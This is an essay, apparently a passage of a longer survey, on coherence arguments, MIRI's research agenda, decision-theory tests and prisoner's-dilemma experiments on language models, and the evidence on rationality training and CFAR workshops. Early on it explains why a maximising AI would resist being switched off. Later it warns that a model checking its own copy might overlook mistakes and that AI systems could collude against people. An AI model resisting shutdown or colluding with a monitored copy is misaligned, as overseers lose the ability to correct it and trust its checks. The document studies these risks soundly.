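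A program that prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry and a cherry to an apple can lose all its money if it will pay $1 for any swap it prefers. Suppose it starts with an apple and $10. A trader offers it a cherry for the apple and $1, then a banana for the cherry and $1, and then the original apple for the banana and $1. The program now has its apple and $7, and after seven more trades it has no money left. Philosophers call this a money pump. No utility function fits the program's preferences, since the apple would need a higher number than the banana, the banana higher than the cherry, and the cherry higher than the apple. Similar arguments support the other conditions, and people in AI safety often call the whole group "coherence arguments".

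Yudkowsky concluded that people would see a sufficiently advanced AI as a maximiser, because they wouldn't be able to spot any pattern of waste in its behaviour. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, had argued in 2008 that self-improving systems would remove such faults from themselves. This matters for safety because maximisers with very different goals share some reasons for action. For example, if a machine has a 90% chance of finishing its task when it is running and no chance when it is off, letting someone switch it off reduces its expected utility from 0.9 to 0. It therefore has a reason to resist unless its utility function also gives weight to being switched off when people ask.

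Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that coherence arguments don't show that an AI will pursue goals in this sense. He considered a robot that only twitches. If we give it a utility function that assigns 1 to the history of the world in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history, the robot maximises expected utility. We can construct such a function for any behaviour, so we can't infer from the fact that a system maximises some utility function whether it will seize resources or resist being switched off.

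Shah is right about the mathematics. The money pump works only on a program whose preferences are about fruit and money. If a robot's preferences were about the sequence of its own movements, paying for the same apple three times might satisfy them. Defenders of the older picture answer that companies won't build such a robot because they want machines that get things done in the world, and that a machine that reliably brings about distant results must in some sense prefer those results to others. Shah accepts that this could be a good argument, but it relies on claims about what people will build and how training works, which the coherence theorems don't establish.

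The philosopher Elliott Thornley went further in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He pointed out that the theorems people in AI safety cited don't prove their frequent claim that an agent will lose things it values unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed only what follows if an agent's preferences meet their conditions, so their theorem doesn't show that other agents will lose anything.

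Thornley concentrated on the condition that an agent must either rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Suppose a woman can't rank a holiday in Rome against one in Oslo, even when $10 is added to either. She starts with Rome plus $10, swaps it for Oslo because she doesn't prefer what she has, and then swaps Oslo for Rome without the $10. She is now $10 worse off. Thornley noticed that she can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up Rome plus $10, she would refuse Rome alone, so nobody can take her money through trades like these, even though she still can't rank the two holidays.

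John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on the theory of agents, replied later that year that such a person still misses opportunities. They compared her to a committee in which every member has a veto. All the members could expect to do better if they agreed in advance that one of them would give way in some cases in return for getting her way in others, and a committee that made enough of these agreements would act like a single maximiser. This gives some agents a reason to fill the gaps in their preferences, but the reason depends on what opportunities they expect, and missing those opportunities isn't the guaranteed loss that people had claimed. The result matters to Thornley because he hopes to train AI systems that have no preference between being switched off earlier and later, and so won't give anything up to influence when it happens. That plan would fail if every capable agent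 had to rank all its options.

### MIRI's research agenda

MIRI brought these questions together in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, a 2014 research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein. Besides decision theory, the agenda covered how an agent should model a world that contains the agent, how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The agenda also covered how to build a machine that accepts correction and how to build one that can learn human values.

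Soares and Fallenstein defended such abstract work with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer with unlimited computing power could play it perfectly, which gave programmers something to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nobody could yet describe a program that would reliably pursue its makers' intended goals, even with unlimited computing power.

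Rob Bensinger of MIRI later explained that they studied decision theory because its puzzles revealed how poorly people understood good reasoning, not because they planned to write functional decision theory into an AI. The result that outsiders most admired was logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016. It assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements and treats those probabilities as market prices. The procedure is far too slow to use, but it guarantees, roughly, that no trader using a fast enough method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The money pump, which began as an argument about what makes preferences rational, had become a test for a mathematical method.

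Outside opinion of the agenda was mixed. Open Philanthropy reviewed it in 2016 and judged that MIRI had made limited progress and that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It still gave MIRI $500,000, and a year later it promised $3.75 million over three years, partly because a machine learning expert had been very impressed by logical induction.

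In 2020 Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the logical induction paper, scored ten areas of AI research by how much they would help prevent existential catastrophe. He gave 3 out of 10 to agent foundations, the field that grew out of MIRI's agenda, and 8 to research on interpreting the inner workings of AI systems. He gave only 1 to teaching AI systems human preferences, which he expected companies to use mostly to sell things. For educational value he gave agent foundations 8 out of 10, the highest score on his list, because he thought it did the most to expose mistaken assumptions. He estimated that MIRI's small staff had made half of all progress in the field. He called the scores entirely subjective, and he had contributed to agent foundations himself.

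Critch gave a numerical argument for getting the basics right. Suppose people hand over a task to an AI a million times, and any one of them could end in disaster. For even a 55% chance that none does, each must be safe with a probability of about 99.99994%, since 0.9999994^1,000,000 is about 0.55. Small errors in our understanding of agents could therefore matter, though the argument doesn't show that MIRI's kind of theory is the way to find them. Critch also warned that a better understanding of decision-making could help someone build a powerful system with bad aims.

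In early 2024, MIRI's leaders announced that they now considered alignment research, including MIRI's own, very unlikely to succeed in time, and they turned to persuading the public and governments. The agent foundations team left MIRI that year. Its members and others have continued the research elsewhere, and some of it has moved closer to machine learning. For example, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes Newcomb's problem in a study of learning agents. These agents use a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced on LessWrong in 2020, in which an agent considers many sets of probabilities at once and prepares for the worst case. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) also addresses Newcomb's problem, using causal models.

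### Testing language models

Researchers have to test language models to find out what decision theory they have picked up in training, because programmers don't write one in. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published several hundred multiple-choice questions to test this in 2024. Some have an agreed answer, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a given case, and test whether a model understands the theories. Others ask what the model itself would do in cases where philosophers disagree, and here the models differed a good deal. Those that understood the theories better were also more likely to choose the answer that evidential decision theory recommends, which in most of these questions is also the one that functional decision theory recommends.

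This pattern has persisted in newer models. By 2026 the correlation between a model's understanding and its preference for the evidential answer was about 0.8 across developers, and 0.97 among Anthropic's models. Anthropic now tests for it before release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes a decision theory evaluation in the alignment assessment.

Nobody knows the cause. Better reasoners may find the arguments for taking one box more convincing. The models may also have learned the view from LessWrong or from writing it influenced, in which case the forum's decision theory would have reached AI systems without anyone programming it in. Or a model may be giving the answer that the person asking seems to want. In one informal test, Claude Fable 5 took both boxes when asked in the ordinary way and only one when told to ignore what philosophers think.

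The scores need careful interpretation. Emery Cooper, who worked on the 2024 questions, looked at 17 questions where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, evidential and functional decision theory agree, so the model departed from both. One of these resembles the smoking case, and the model chose the equivalent of giving up smoking, which neither theory recommends if the agent already knows about its urge to smoke. Cooper excluded another 16 questions because they also measure something else. In one, the model had to say whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer that her new system will learn to follow causal decision theory. The model answered no, which counts as a "causal" answer, but it might only have thought that the programmer didn't need to know.

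A model's answers about a thought experiment may also differ from its choices in a game. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten decisions from each model at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected nearly every time. Six of the nine defected at 0%, cooperated more as the figure rose, and reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

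The other three behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, and tended to reason as if it couldn't influence the other player, much as a causal agent would. GPT-4o chose roughly at random. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of ten games at 80% but in none at 100%, where the case for cooperating is strongest. With only ten games at each level, the exact rates are uncertain, but a drop from seven to none is unlikely to be chance.

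Many of the models that cooperated treated the similarity figure as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. That probability doesn't specify what the other player does otherwise, which can change the decision. With the payoffs in the table above, a player who expects the other to make the opposite choice in those cases should cooperate only if similarity exceeds 71%. Most models assumed that the other player would defect. Cooperating is then worth $3 times the similarity and defecting is worth $1, so cooperating is better if similarity exceeds one third. At 50% similarity, two agents could follow the same theory and act differently because they made different assumptions about what the other player does otherwise.

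The models mostly gave their own gain as a reason for cooperating, and seldom mentioned the total for both players. Yudkowsky and Soares would hope for this, since their agent cooperates with its copy without caring about the copy. But the models were easy to influence. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to similarity scores that were random noise, which an agent working out what depended on its decision would have ignored. Three models cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a score existed but wasn't available. Some models cooperated less when the researchers described the same measure in terms of differences rather than similarities.

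Cooperation also became much harder with more players. If each of nine other players has an independent 95% chance of making the same choice as the agent, the chance that all nine will do so is 63%.

Whether people should want AI systems to cooperate in this way depends on what the systems are doing. Two companies' delivery robots might avoid a standoff at a junction. But if one copy of a model is checking another copy's work, the same reasoning could lead the checker to overlook mistakes on the assumption that the other copy would do the same. Critch similarly warned that research on groups of AI systems, while it could reduce destructive conflict between them, could also help them collude and leave people out.

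## Does training in rationality help people achieve their goals?

A programmer can try to build a better way of making decisions into a machine, but people have to practise one, which takes time they could have spent pursuing their goals. There is fairly good evidence that people who reason badly get worse results in life, and that short courses reduce some common errors. But there is very little evidence that LessWrong's own methods make people more successful, as members of the community have pointed out since the forum was about a month old.

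### Reasoning and life outcomes

In 2007 the decision researchers Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff gave 360 adults from the Pittsburgh area a set of reasoning tasks. Some repeated the same choice in different words to see whether people answered consistently. Others tested whether people would persist with a bad plan because they had already paid for it, or whether they were right as often as they expected to be. The researchers also asked about experiences that a better decision might have prevented, from a blistering sunburn to bankruptcy.

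People who did well on the tasks reported fewer of these experiences. The correlation was about 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a normal distribution, someone in the better half for reasoning has about a 60% chance of being in the better half for outcomes. The relationship remained after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability and social background, so these don't fully explain it.

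This doesn't show that good reasoning caused the good outcomes. A cautious temperament could improve both, and going bankrupt might make it harder to concentrate on a test. Parker and other colleagues later compared people's test scores at ages 19 and 30. Those who did well the first time tended to do well again, and higher scorers reported less delinquency. The ability therefore seems fairly stable, which may mean that it is hard to change. Neither study included training. The 2007 list also records only the disasters people avoided, so a person could get a perfect score without having achieved much.

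### What a short course can change

Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested training directly in 2015. In two experiments with about 240 people each, participants either played a computer game or watched a video about three biases, such as the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already believes. The games gave players practice and feedback on their mistakes. Immediately afterwards, measured bias had fallen by at least 32% among players and 19% among viewers. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24% and 19%.

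These are large effects for a single session. But both groups received training, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests more than once, and the tests covered the same biases as the lessons. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge addressed part of this objection in 2019 with 290 graduate students, whose timetables determined whether they had the training before or after working on a business case. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students that it had anything to do with bias. Students who had already had the training were less likely to choose the worse option. A business case is closer to real life than a quiz, but the students' decisions had no real consequences.

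The strongest evidence comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, took part in four years of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. It randomly assigned some volunteers to a lesson of less than an hour on estimating probabilities. The lesson taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events have happened. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that it improved accuracy by 6% to 11% compared with no training.

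The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome. In its simplest form, a 70% forecast for an event that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. A 10% improvement would reduce this to 0.081, about the score for a 71.5% forecast. The lesson therefore makes little difference to any one forecast, but it takes less than an hour, and it worked on questions about real events rather than questions written to illustrate a bias.

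A better forecast helps a person achieve her goals only if it changes what she does, and reducing a bias helps only if the bias was hindering her. In an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and try to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three. Many guess "numbers going up by two" and propose only sets that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12. They never discover that any three increasing numbers fit the rule.

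Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that testing cases that fit your guess, which psychologists had treated as a bias, works well when the true rule is narrow. Suppose there are 1,000 possible cases. A woman's guess covers 10 of them and the true rule covers 10, with 5 in common. If she tests a case that fits her guess, there is a 50% chance that it will prove her wrong. If she tests one that doesn't fit, the chance is 5 in 990, or about 0.5%. A course that trained her out of testing cases that fit would make her slower to find her mistake.

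### CFAR's studies of its participants

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which grew out of MIRI, runs rationality workshops and has tried to measure whether they work. Its first attempt, in 2012, was a trial that offered places to some applicants at random and used others as a comparison group. This was the right design, because the two groups should differ only by chance and by the workshop. But the trial had too few people to detect anything other than a very large effect.

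In a follow-up study published in 2015, CFAR surveyed more than 100 participants before their workshop and again about a year later. On average, they reported being more satisfied with their lives, more emotionally stable, and more effective in their work. Their performance on questions about cognitive biases didn't improve significantly, but the study had too few people to detect three of the four biases in the first place, so this isn't strong evidence that the workshops had no effect on biases.

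The follow-up study had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the workshop. People often sign up for a course when things are going badly. Suppose a man's life satisfaction averages 6 out of 10, and he applies in a year when it has fallen to 5. A year later, it will probably be closer to 6 whether he attends or not. Participants had also spent several days and a lot of money on the workshop, which gave them a reason to believe it had helped.

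A trial would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a small but worthwhile improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation. Nobody seems to have run a trial that large on CFAR's methods or on anything else that LessWrong teaches.

### "It's not that great"

In April 2009, long before any of these CFAR studies, Scott Alexander, later one of the community's most popular writers, posted *Extreme Rationality* on LessWrong. He used the term for what people learn from the forum and similar programmes beyond what an intelligent, scientifically literate person already knows. He accepted that ordinary rationality has enormous benefits. This distinction limits the Pittsburgh study as evidence in LessWrong's favour, because the study compared people across the general population and most of the forum's readers were probably well above average before they arrived.

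Alexander had gained a good deal of clarity from Yudkowsky's essays but hardly any practical benefits that he could think of, such as money, status or scientific discoveries. When another reader had asked people to list the benefits they had gained, only a handful replied, and most of what they described wasn't very practical. Alexander thought even these replies probably overstated the benefits, since people who have spent a long time learning something want to believe that it helped. He also considered general semantics, an earlier programme for clearer thinking founded by Alfred Korzybski. Its followers didn't include an unusual number of geniuses, and the only one Alexander knew of who had built a vast fortune on Korzybski's ideas was L. Ron Hubbard, who replaced most of their substance and founded Scientology.

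Scott Alexander's main explanation for why knowing more and deciding better might not make people more successful, as it seemingly should, was limited willpower. He compared willpower to the ingredient that runs out first in a chemical reaction, after which adding more of the others produces nothing more. Even if willpower isn't such a strict limit, it can matter more than reasoning. Suppose a man makes the right decision 60% of the time and carries out 30% of his decisions, so that he does the right thing 18% of the time. Making the right decision 90% of the time would raise that to 27%, while carrying out 60% of his decisions instead would raise it to 36%.

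Alexander also thought that most people reason well enough when something practical depends on it, however wild their views on politics or religion. A good pool player doesn't calculate the path of the balls, and studying calculus wouldn't improve her shots much. Success also depends on luck, height, social skills and much else. He argued that anyone with ordinary good sense, not just a rationalist, could find out whether clothes affect success and learn to dress well.

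He guessed that the correlation between extreme rationality and success was about 0.1, or perhaps 0.2 in a field like finance. At 0.1, someone in the top half for extreme rationality has a 53% chance of being in the top half for success. Someone more rational than 98% of people would, on average, be more successful than about 58% of them. He had very little data, but his guess fits what people had reported better than the idea that rationality is the main cause of success.

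He suggested that readers test this by counting their conscious decisions and noting how often LessWrong's techniques had a serious chance of changing the result, and whether they then did what they had decided. When he tried this for a few days, he found that he almost never used the techniques, and that when he did, he often failed to follow through. He admitted that one person's tally over a few days proves little, but it shows how a sound technique can still make almost no difference. If someone uses a technique in 10 of every 100 decisions, it changes a third of those, and she acts on half of the changes, then fewer than 2 decisions in 100 turn out differently.

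In the discussion that followed, one commenter listed mistakes that people predictably make, such as training for years to enter a profession for the money without looking up what it pays. Another answered that a simple reminder could prevent most of these and would take far less time than reading the whole forum. Yudkowsky replied that he had developed his techniques to solve his own problem, and that in 2000 he hadn't been remotely capable of doing his job. He hoped that others would extend the techniques to their problems. Alexander didn't think Yudkowsky was a good test case, because his job was to design a rational agent, and ideas about rationality are unusually practical for that job.

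He later softened his view a little, accepting the doctors who developed evidence-based medicine as examples of people who had used formal methods of reasoning to good effect. He had overlooked them because he was looking for heroes, and their success looked like gains of a few per cent a year.

### Reading about it and practising it

In September 2010 Patri Friedman, who had co-founded an institute to promote settlements at sea, argued that LessWrong worked against instrumental rationality. He said that reading clever essays is enjoyable and feels like self-improvement, so people do it instead of the practice that would improve them. Whether he was right depends on what readers would otherwise have done, since an hour on the forum may set back someone who would have spent it working on her business, but not someone who would have watched television.

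Anna Salamon, who later co-founded CFAR, wrote *Humans Are Not Automatically Strategic* the same month. She observed that people can have a goal for years without asking exactly what they want, how they would know if they were getting closer, or how others have managed it. They seldom try several methods and track which ones work. She thought people could learn to do these things, but that having a goal doesn't make them do so. It is hard to believe that people already pursue their goals as well as they could, but the essay can't show that a workshop would change their habits.

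Yudkowsky eventually agreed with much of this criticism. He wrote that he had treated the theory as the hard part when the real difficulty was working out how to practise it, and that he had said too much about belief and too little about action. His examples were mostly large, abstract problems, which are harder to practise on than everyday ones.

### Where are the winners?

People kept writing essays about why rationalists weren't more successful. *No Really, Why Aren't Rationalists Winning?* (2018) argued that they would be winning if LessWrong had first attracted competent business people and health enthusiasts instead of scientists and Harry Potter fans. This may be true, but their success would be poor evidence for the training, because those people would probably have done well anyway. For the same reason, it proves little that LessWrong readers did better on a set of bias tests than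 other groups had, as Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, pointed out in 2012. The forum may simply attract people who are good at such tests.

In September 2020 a blogger asked, "So where are all the winners?" The blogger thought of people such as Bostrom, Karnofsky and MacAskill, but felt it was cheating to count people who had succeeded largely by persuading others that rationalism was important. The blogger still planned to keep reading rationalist blogs because they made life less lonely. Readers in effective altruism replied that few rationalists were trying to get rich, and that the early ones had contributed ideas as well as recruits to AI alignment. One reader predicted that more than a quarter of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, had some connection with the rationalist community, but conceded after running a poll that this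 was probably wrong.

Counting famous winners is a weak test of rationality training. Suppose 1 in 10,000 people with a similar education becomes famous for building a company, and the community has 5,000 members. If training has no effect, we should expect an average of 0.5 famous founders, with a 39% chance of at least one. If training doubles each member's chances, which would be an astonishing result, the chance of at least one rises only to 63%. Either way, the community could easily have no famous founders or a few. Comparing ordinary outcomes among similar people with and without the training would be a much better test.

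In June 2026 a former organiser of LessWrong events in Saint Petersburg, who had practised CFAR's techniques and tried to teach them, concluded that they had been almost useless. In one technique, goal factoring, people list everything an activity achieves for them and look for easier ways to achieve each item. CFAR's example is a teacher who has to mark students' work and thinks of having them mark one another's. The organiser argued that people often think of such ideas without making a list, and that nobody has shown when making one is worth the effort. Using the technique for every decision would be exhausting, but someone who used it rarely would probably miss the occasions when it mattered. This is one person's testimony, and the organiser admitted that it is comforting to blame an ideology for one's own problems. But the organiser did consider the effort of using the techniques, which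 the workshop studies didn't count.

### Karnofsky's assessment of MIRI

Holden Karnofsky applied the standard of winning to MIRI. In the comments on GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a short post about a MIRI conference, he wrote that projects with tangible results in the short or medium term are easier to hold accountable and more likely to succeed. About six months later, in an exchange available from Open Philanthropy (2011), he told MIRI that if its people really had rare insight and rationality, they should be able to turn these into impressive achievements, such as patents or commercially viable inventions. He wanted such achievements as evidence about MIRI's people, though he didn't think MIRI needed patents to accomplish its mission.

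In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell wouldn't recommend the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He wrote that its staff and supporters often talked as if they were more rational than other people, and that they were setting up a group to train others. He thought the best evidence of superior rationality would be a successful company, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or wealth and power, and he didn't see much of any of these. Supporters told him to read the Sequences. He had read most of them and disagreed with very little, but he compared them to enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the writer can play.

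Karnofsky thought the belief was harmful as well as unsupported. People who consider themselves unusually rational may decide that anyone who rejects their argument is reasoning badly, when they should be improving the argument. They may also hire people who already agree with them and trust untested theories too much. Karnofsky noted that someone had stolen about $118,000 from MIRI in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget, which suggested poor hiring or financial controls. He wanted MIRI to take on a harmless project, ideally a commercial one, whose success outsiders could recognise.

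Muehlhauser wrote in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) that rationality predicts success only when other things are equal, and then only weakly, at least at the levels people knew how to teach. He said that inheriting a billion dollars was a more reliable route. He added that people could follow Yudkowsky's advice not to envy others' choices and still envy their money, intelligence and capacity for hard work. A commercial project would have distracted MIRI from its research, and a forecast that takes thirty years to check gives slow feedback.

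The more closely rationality and success go together, the more MIRI's lack of achievements should count against the idea that it is unusually rational. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a group is unusually rational. If 30% of such groups achieve something impressive by a certain age, compared with 20% of others, then learning that this group hasn't lowers the probability only to 47%. If the figures are 80% and 20%, it falls to 20%. Karnofsky replied that he thought rationality was a strong predictor of success among people as well educated and comfortable as MIRI's supporters. Muehlhauser answered that the people in the studies he had in mind were also privileged Westerners.

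Muehlhauser and Karnofsky may have been talking about different things. Another reader suggested that psychologists' tests measure the most obviously irrational mistakes, which aren't the ones that do people the most harm. Few people's lives go wrong because a random number influenced their guess about how many African countries are in the United Nations. On this view, Muehlhauser could be right about rationality as psychologists test it, and Karnofsky about instrumental rationality as LessWrong defines it.

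If rationality has only a weak effect on success, as Muehlhauser argued, then MIRI can be rational and still unimpressive, but its rationality is also only a weak reason to expect it to succeed. He acknowledged that the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which worked on similarly long-range questions, had many peer-reviewed publications and some major awards, so the long wait for results can't fully explain MIRI's record. He also conceded that people at MIRI, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality, and that its leaders had at times been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He helped launch CFAR partly because MIRI's own staff needed to become more rational.

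### Does it help most where feedback is scarce?

In *When is rationality useful?* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo tries to reconcile his doubts about rationality training with the fact that it has helped some people, including him. He treats success as a combination of doing useful things and avoiding mistakes, and claims that rationality helps mainly with avoiding mistakes. It can stop someone from wasting a day, but it does little to help them work happily for twelve hours, which takes a strong work ethic and a love of the subject.

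Training in rationality should therefore be least useful where mistakes do little harm and people learn quickly from them, as in chess. Ngo expected it to do little for entrepreneurs, who face too many unpredictable details to work everything out in advance. He expected it to help most where people won't learn of an error from others or from events, as in philosophy, or where a single error would be disastrous. Colleagues usually notice faults in our ideas that we miss, and he thought the main benefit he had gained from rationality was learning to notice some of these faults himself.

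Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, makes a similar argument in *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*. He thinks rationality is valuable when information is scarce and the people around us don't know what to do. His example is early 2020, when he thinks rationalists responded well to the coronavirus, though he adds that they kept up strict precautions for too long. In ordinary life, copying one's neighbours and working hard may be a better plan than spending years learning to judge advice. Arnold also warns teachers against judging a course by its students' general success, because success comes slowly and depends on much else. A course designed to produce it would tend to turn into general self-help. Unlike Ngo, he thinks rationality is quite useful for starting a company, because common wisdom isn't enough to outperform competitors who have it too.

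A randomised trial of 116 Italian start-ups, reported by Arnaldo Camuffo and colleagues in 2020, bears on this disagreement. All the start-ups received ten sessions of business training, and half also learned to state a theory of why their idea would work and to test it as a scientist would. Over about a year, these firms performed better and were more likely to switch to a different idea. A larger study in 2024, covering 759 firms in four trials, found that the scientific training made firms more likely to abandon their idea. The training seems to have helped people notice that an idea was bad, as Ngo's theory predicts. But it did so in a field where he expected little benefit, so careful reasoning is still useful when feedback is plentiful, because people have to decide what to test and whether to believe the result.

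The claim that people reason poorly without feedback has better support. In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people get the chance to do so. By this standard, an experienced firefighter's sense that a building is about to collapse may deserve trust, but a stock-picker's confidence in a share usually doesn't. People therefore need help where feedback is poor, but it is unclear whether training provides it, and nobody seems to have compared how much the same course helps in fields with good and poor feedback. In Morewedge's experiments, the games with feedback and practice worked better than the videos. Someone who wants to reason well without feedback may therefore have to learn where there is plenty and hope that the skill carries over.

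### Why AI safety is a hard place to test this

By this reasoning, AI safety looks like one of the best uses for rationality training. Arnold says this is a major reason LessWrong discusses the two subjects together. If an extremely capable AI with the wrong goals causes a catastrophe, nobody will be able to learn from the mistake and try again, so researchers would have to find the error beforehand by thinking.

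Ngo doubted that this applies to most AI safety research. He thought a researcher's few best ideas matter far more than her mistakes. Suppose one researcher has ten ideas, one worth 100 and the others worth nothing, while her colleague has ten worth 5 each. The first researcher contributes twice as much, although she is usually wrong. Ngo made a partial exception for work that depends on long chains of reasoning about extreme hypothetical cases, because such work resembles philosophy.

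The example works only if somebody can recognise the good idea and discard the rest. Researchers usually have time to do this, but people deciding whether to build or release a system may not. Yudkowsky's 1997 plan was bad, but it did no damage because he never carried it out. By his own account, he took about five years to see what was wrong with it. Ngo's point is therefore stronger for research than for the decisions that companies and governments base on it.

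Karnofsky, by contrast, thought complicated plans usually fail without feedback, however carefully people have reasoned, so he would rather look for work that can be tested than rely on better thinkers. The two approaches are compatible, but his lets outsiders check whether it is working. It has also become easier to follow, because researchers can now run experiments on language models and find out within days that they were wrong, whereas in 2012 there was no advanced AI to study. To the extent that these experiments are informative about more dangerous systems, Ngo's argument gives people in AI safety less reason to seek special training.

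The lack of feedback that makes training attractive also makes its benefits hard to measure. Suppose 10% of untrained researchers would make an important contribution to AI safety, and training raises this to 12%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, we would need about 3,800 researchers in each group, which is probably more than the whole field could supply. Somebody would also have to judge which contributions were important, and the people best placed to judge mostly disagree about which research is useful. Studies of life satisfaction or forecasting can't answer the two questions a reader asked Yudkowsky in 2009: whether he had any evidence that he had become better at his job, and whether the job was any closer to completion.

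Good forecasters don't settle the matter either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. An AI did so in July 2025. The institute won't be able to score the extinction forecasts in the same way for decades.

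## How did rationality workshops become a route into AI safety work?

CFAR's workshops introduced many people to AI safety, whether or not they made them more rational. According to *What's going on at CFAR?* (Salamon, 2025), about 1,900 guests attended a programme of at least four and a half days, and some of them then moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work at MIRI or on related projects. Anna Salamon, who often ran CFAR, and most of its donors wanted this to happen. But for its first few years CFAR was officially cause-neutral, meaning it offered to help people think without favouring any cause in advance.

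### From minicamps to workshops

MIRI ran its first rationality "minicamps" in 2011 and more in 2012. Salamon has recalled that the original plan was to reach hundreds of thousands or even millions of people through clubs and schools. Yudkowsky tried to write a lesson on sunk costs that someone with little training could read aloud to a local group. By 2012 they had mostly turned to teaching fewer people in person, and CFAR soon separated from MIRI to do this.

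CFAR ran about sixty retreats of four days or longer between 2012 and 2020, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). A standard workshop cost $3,900. About 25 guests stayed in one house with the instructors, took classes in pairs and small groups, and talked over meals and into the evening. Salamon thinks people need two days to get used to a group of strangers, which leaves two and a half days for unusually frank conversation.

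One of the standard classes taught trigger-action plans. Suppose a woman keeps meaning to phone her father. She chooses a trigger she can't miss, such as hanging up her keys when she gets home, and an action small enough to do at once, such as opening his number on her phone. She imagines the two together several times so that the trigger will remind her of the action. If she still forgets, she changes the trigger or the action.

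Psychologists call such plans implementation intentions, and the evidence for them is better than the evidence for most of what CFAR taught. Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests in 2006 and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a normal distribution, a typical person with a plan does better than about 74% of people without one. But in most of these experiments people had one plan for one goal, so we can't tell from them whether someone who learns the method on a retreat will still be making plans a year later.

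Double crux is a technique for two people who disagree. Each looks for a crux, a belief that would change their position if it turned out to be false. Suppose a man opposes closing a street to cars because he thinks local shops would lose customers, and his neighbour supports the closure because she thinks they wouldn't. If each would switch sides on learning they were wrong about the shops, they share a crux, so they can stop arguing about the street and find out what happened to shops in towns that closed one. If he would still oppose the closure because he needs the street to drive to work, the shops weren't his crux, and they have to look again.

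Neither technique has anything to do with AI. But Salamon writes that guests became able, at least briefly, to consider changing things they had taken for granted, including their careers. The instructors and other guests around them often thought that AI might kill everyone.

### How much of it was about AI?

The 2012 minicamps included a class or two on AI safety. Salamon later said that CFAR then dropped the subject from its official programme, but that AI safety remained a large part of her own motivation. It was partly why she tried to keep control of the organisation, and it affected whom she admitted. It was also why she wanted the workshops to cover Bayesian reasoning, which she thought people needed to follow the argument about AI risk. She doesn't think Julia Galef, who joined CFAR in 2012 and helped lead it, had the same motive.

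One reader told her that the argument needed no such preparation. About fifteen years earlier, when he knew nothing about Bayesian reasoning, he had read a short story about postage stamps and become convinced that AI would soon kill everyone. He thought the real obstacle was that people are reluctant to take abstract ideas seriously, and that finding people who already do might be easier than training others. If he is right, the workshops may have worked more by gathering such people than by teaching them.

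Salamon's description of the guests she valued most fits this explanation. She writes that she was frightened about AI all the time and looked for people with mathematical or programming ability who thought in ways MIRI would recognise. She also valued people who might donate, organise other alumni or spread the community's culture. She was too tired to take much interest in guests with other skills. Most of CFAR's donations came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they expected it to reduce the risk in other ways.

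This makes it hard to tell how many careers the workshops changed. Suppose 20 of every 100 guests later worked in AI safety, but CFAR had chosen its guests so well that 15 of them would have done so anyway. Someone counting alumni would credit the workshops with 20 careers, although the workshops caused only five.

### Programmes for AI researchers

From about 2015, CFAR also ran programmes specifically for people who might work on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds and campaigns for AI safety, recommended a grant of $111,757 for one of them. According to *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016), CFAR would hold a workshop in 2016 for 45 of the most promising AI students, from undergraduates to postdocs, and then keep in touch with them so that they could work together and pass on what they had learned. The grant came to about $2,500 a student. The proposal claimed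 that, according to leaders in AI alignment, practice in overcoming biases had been crucial to the field's progress.

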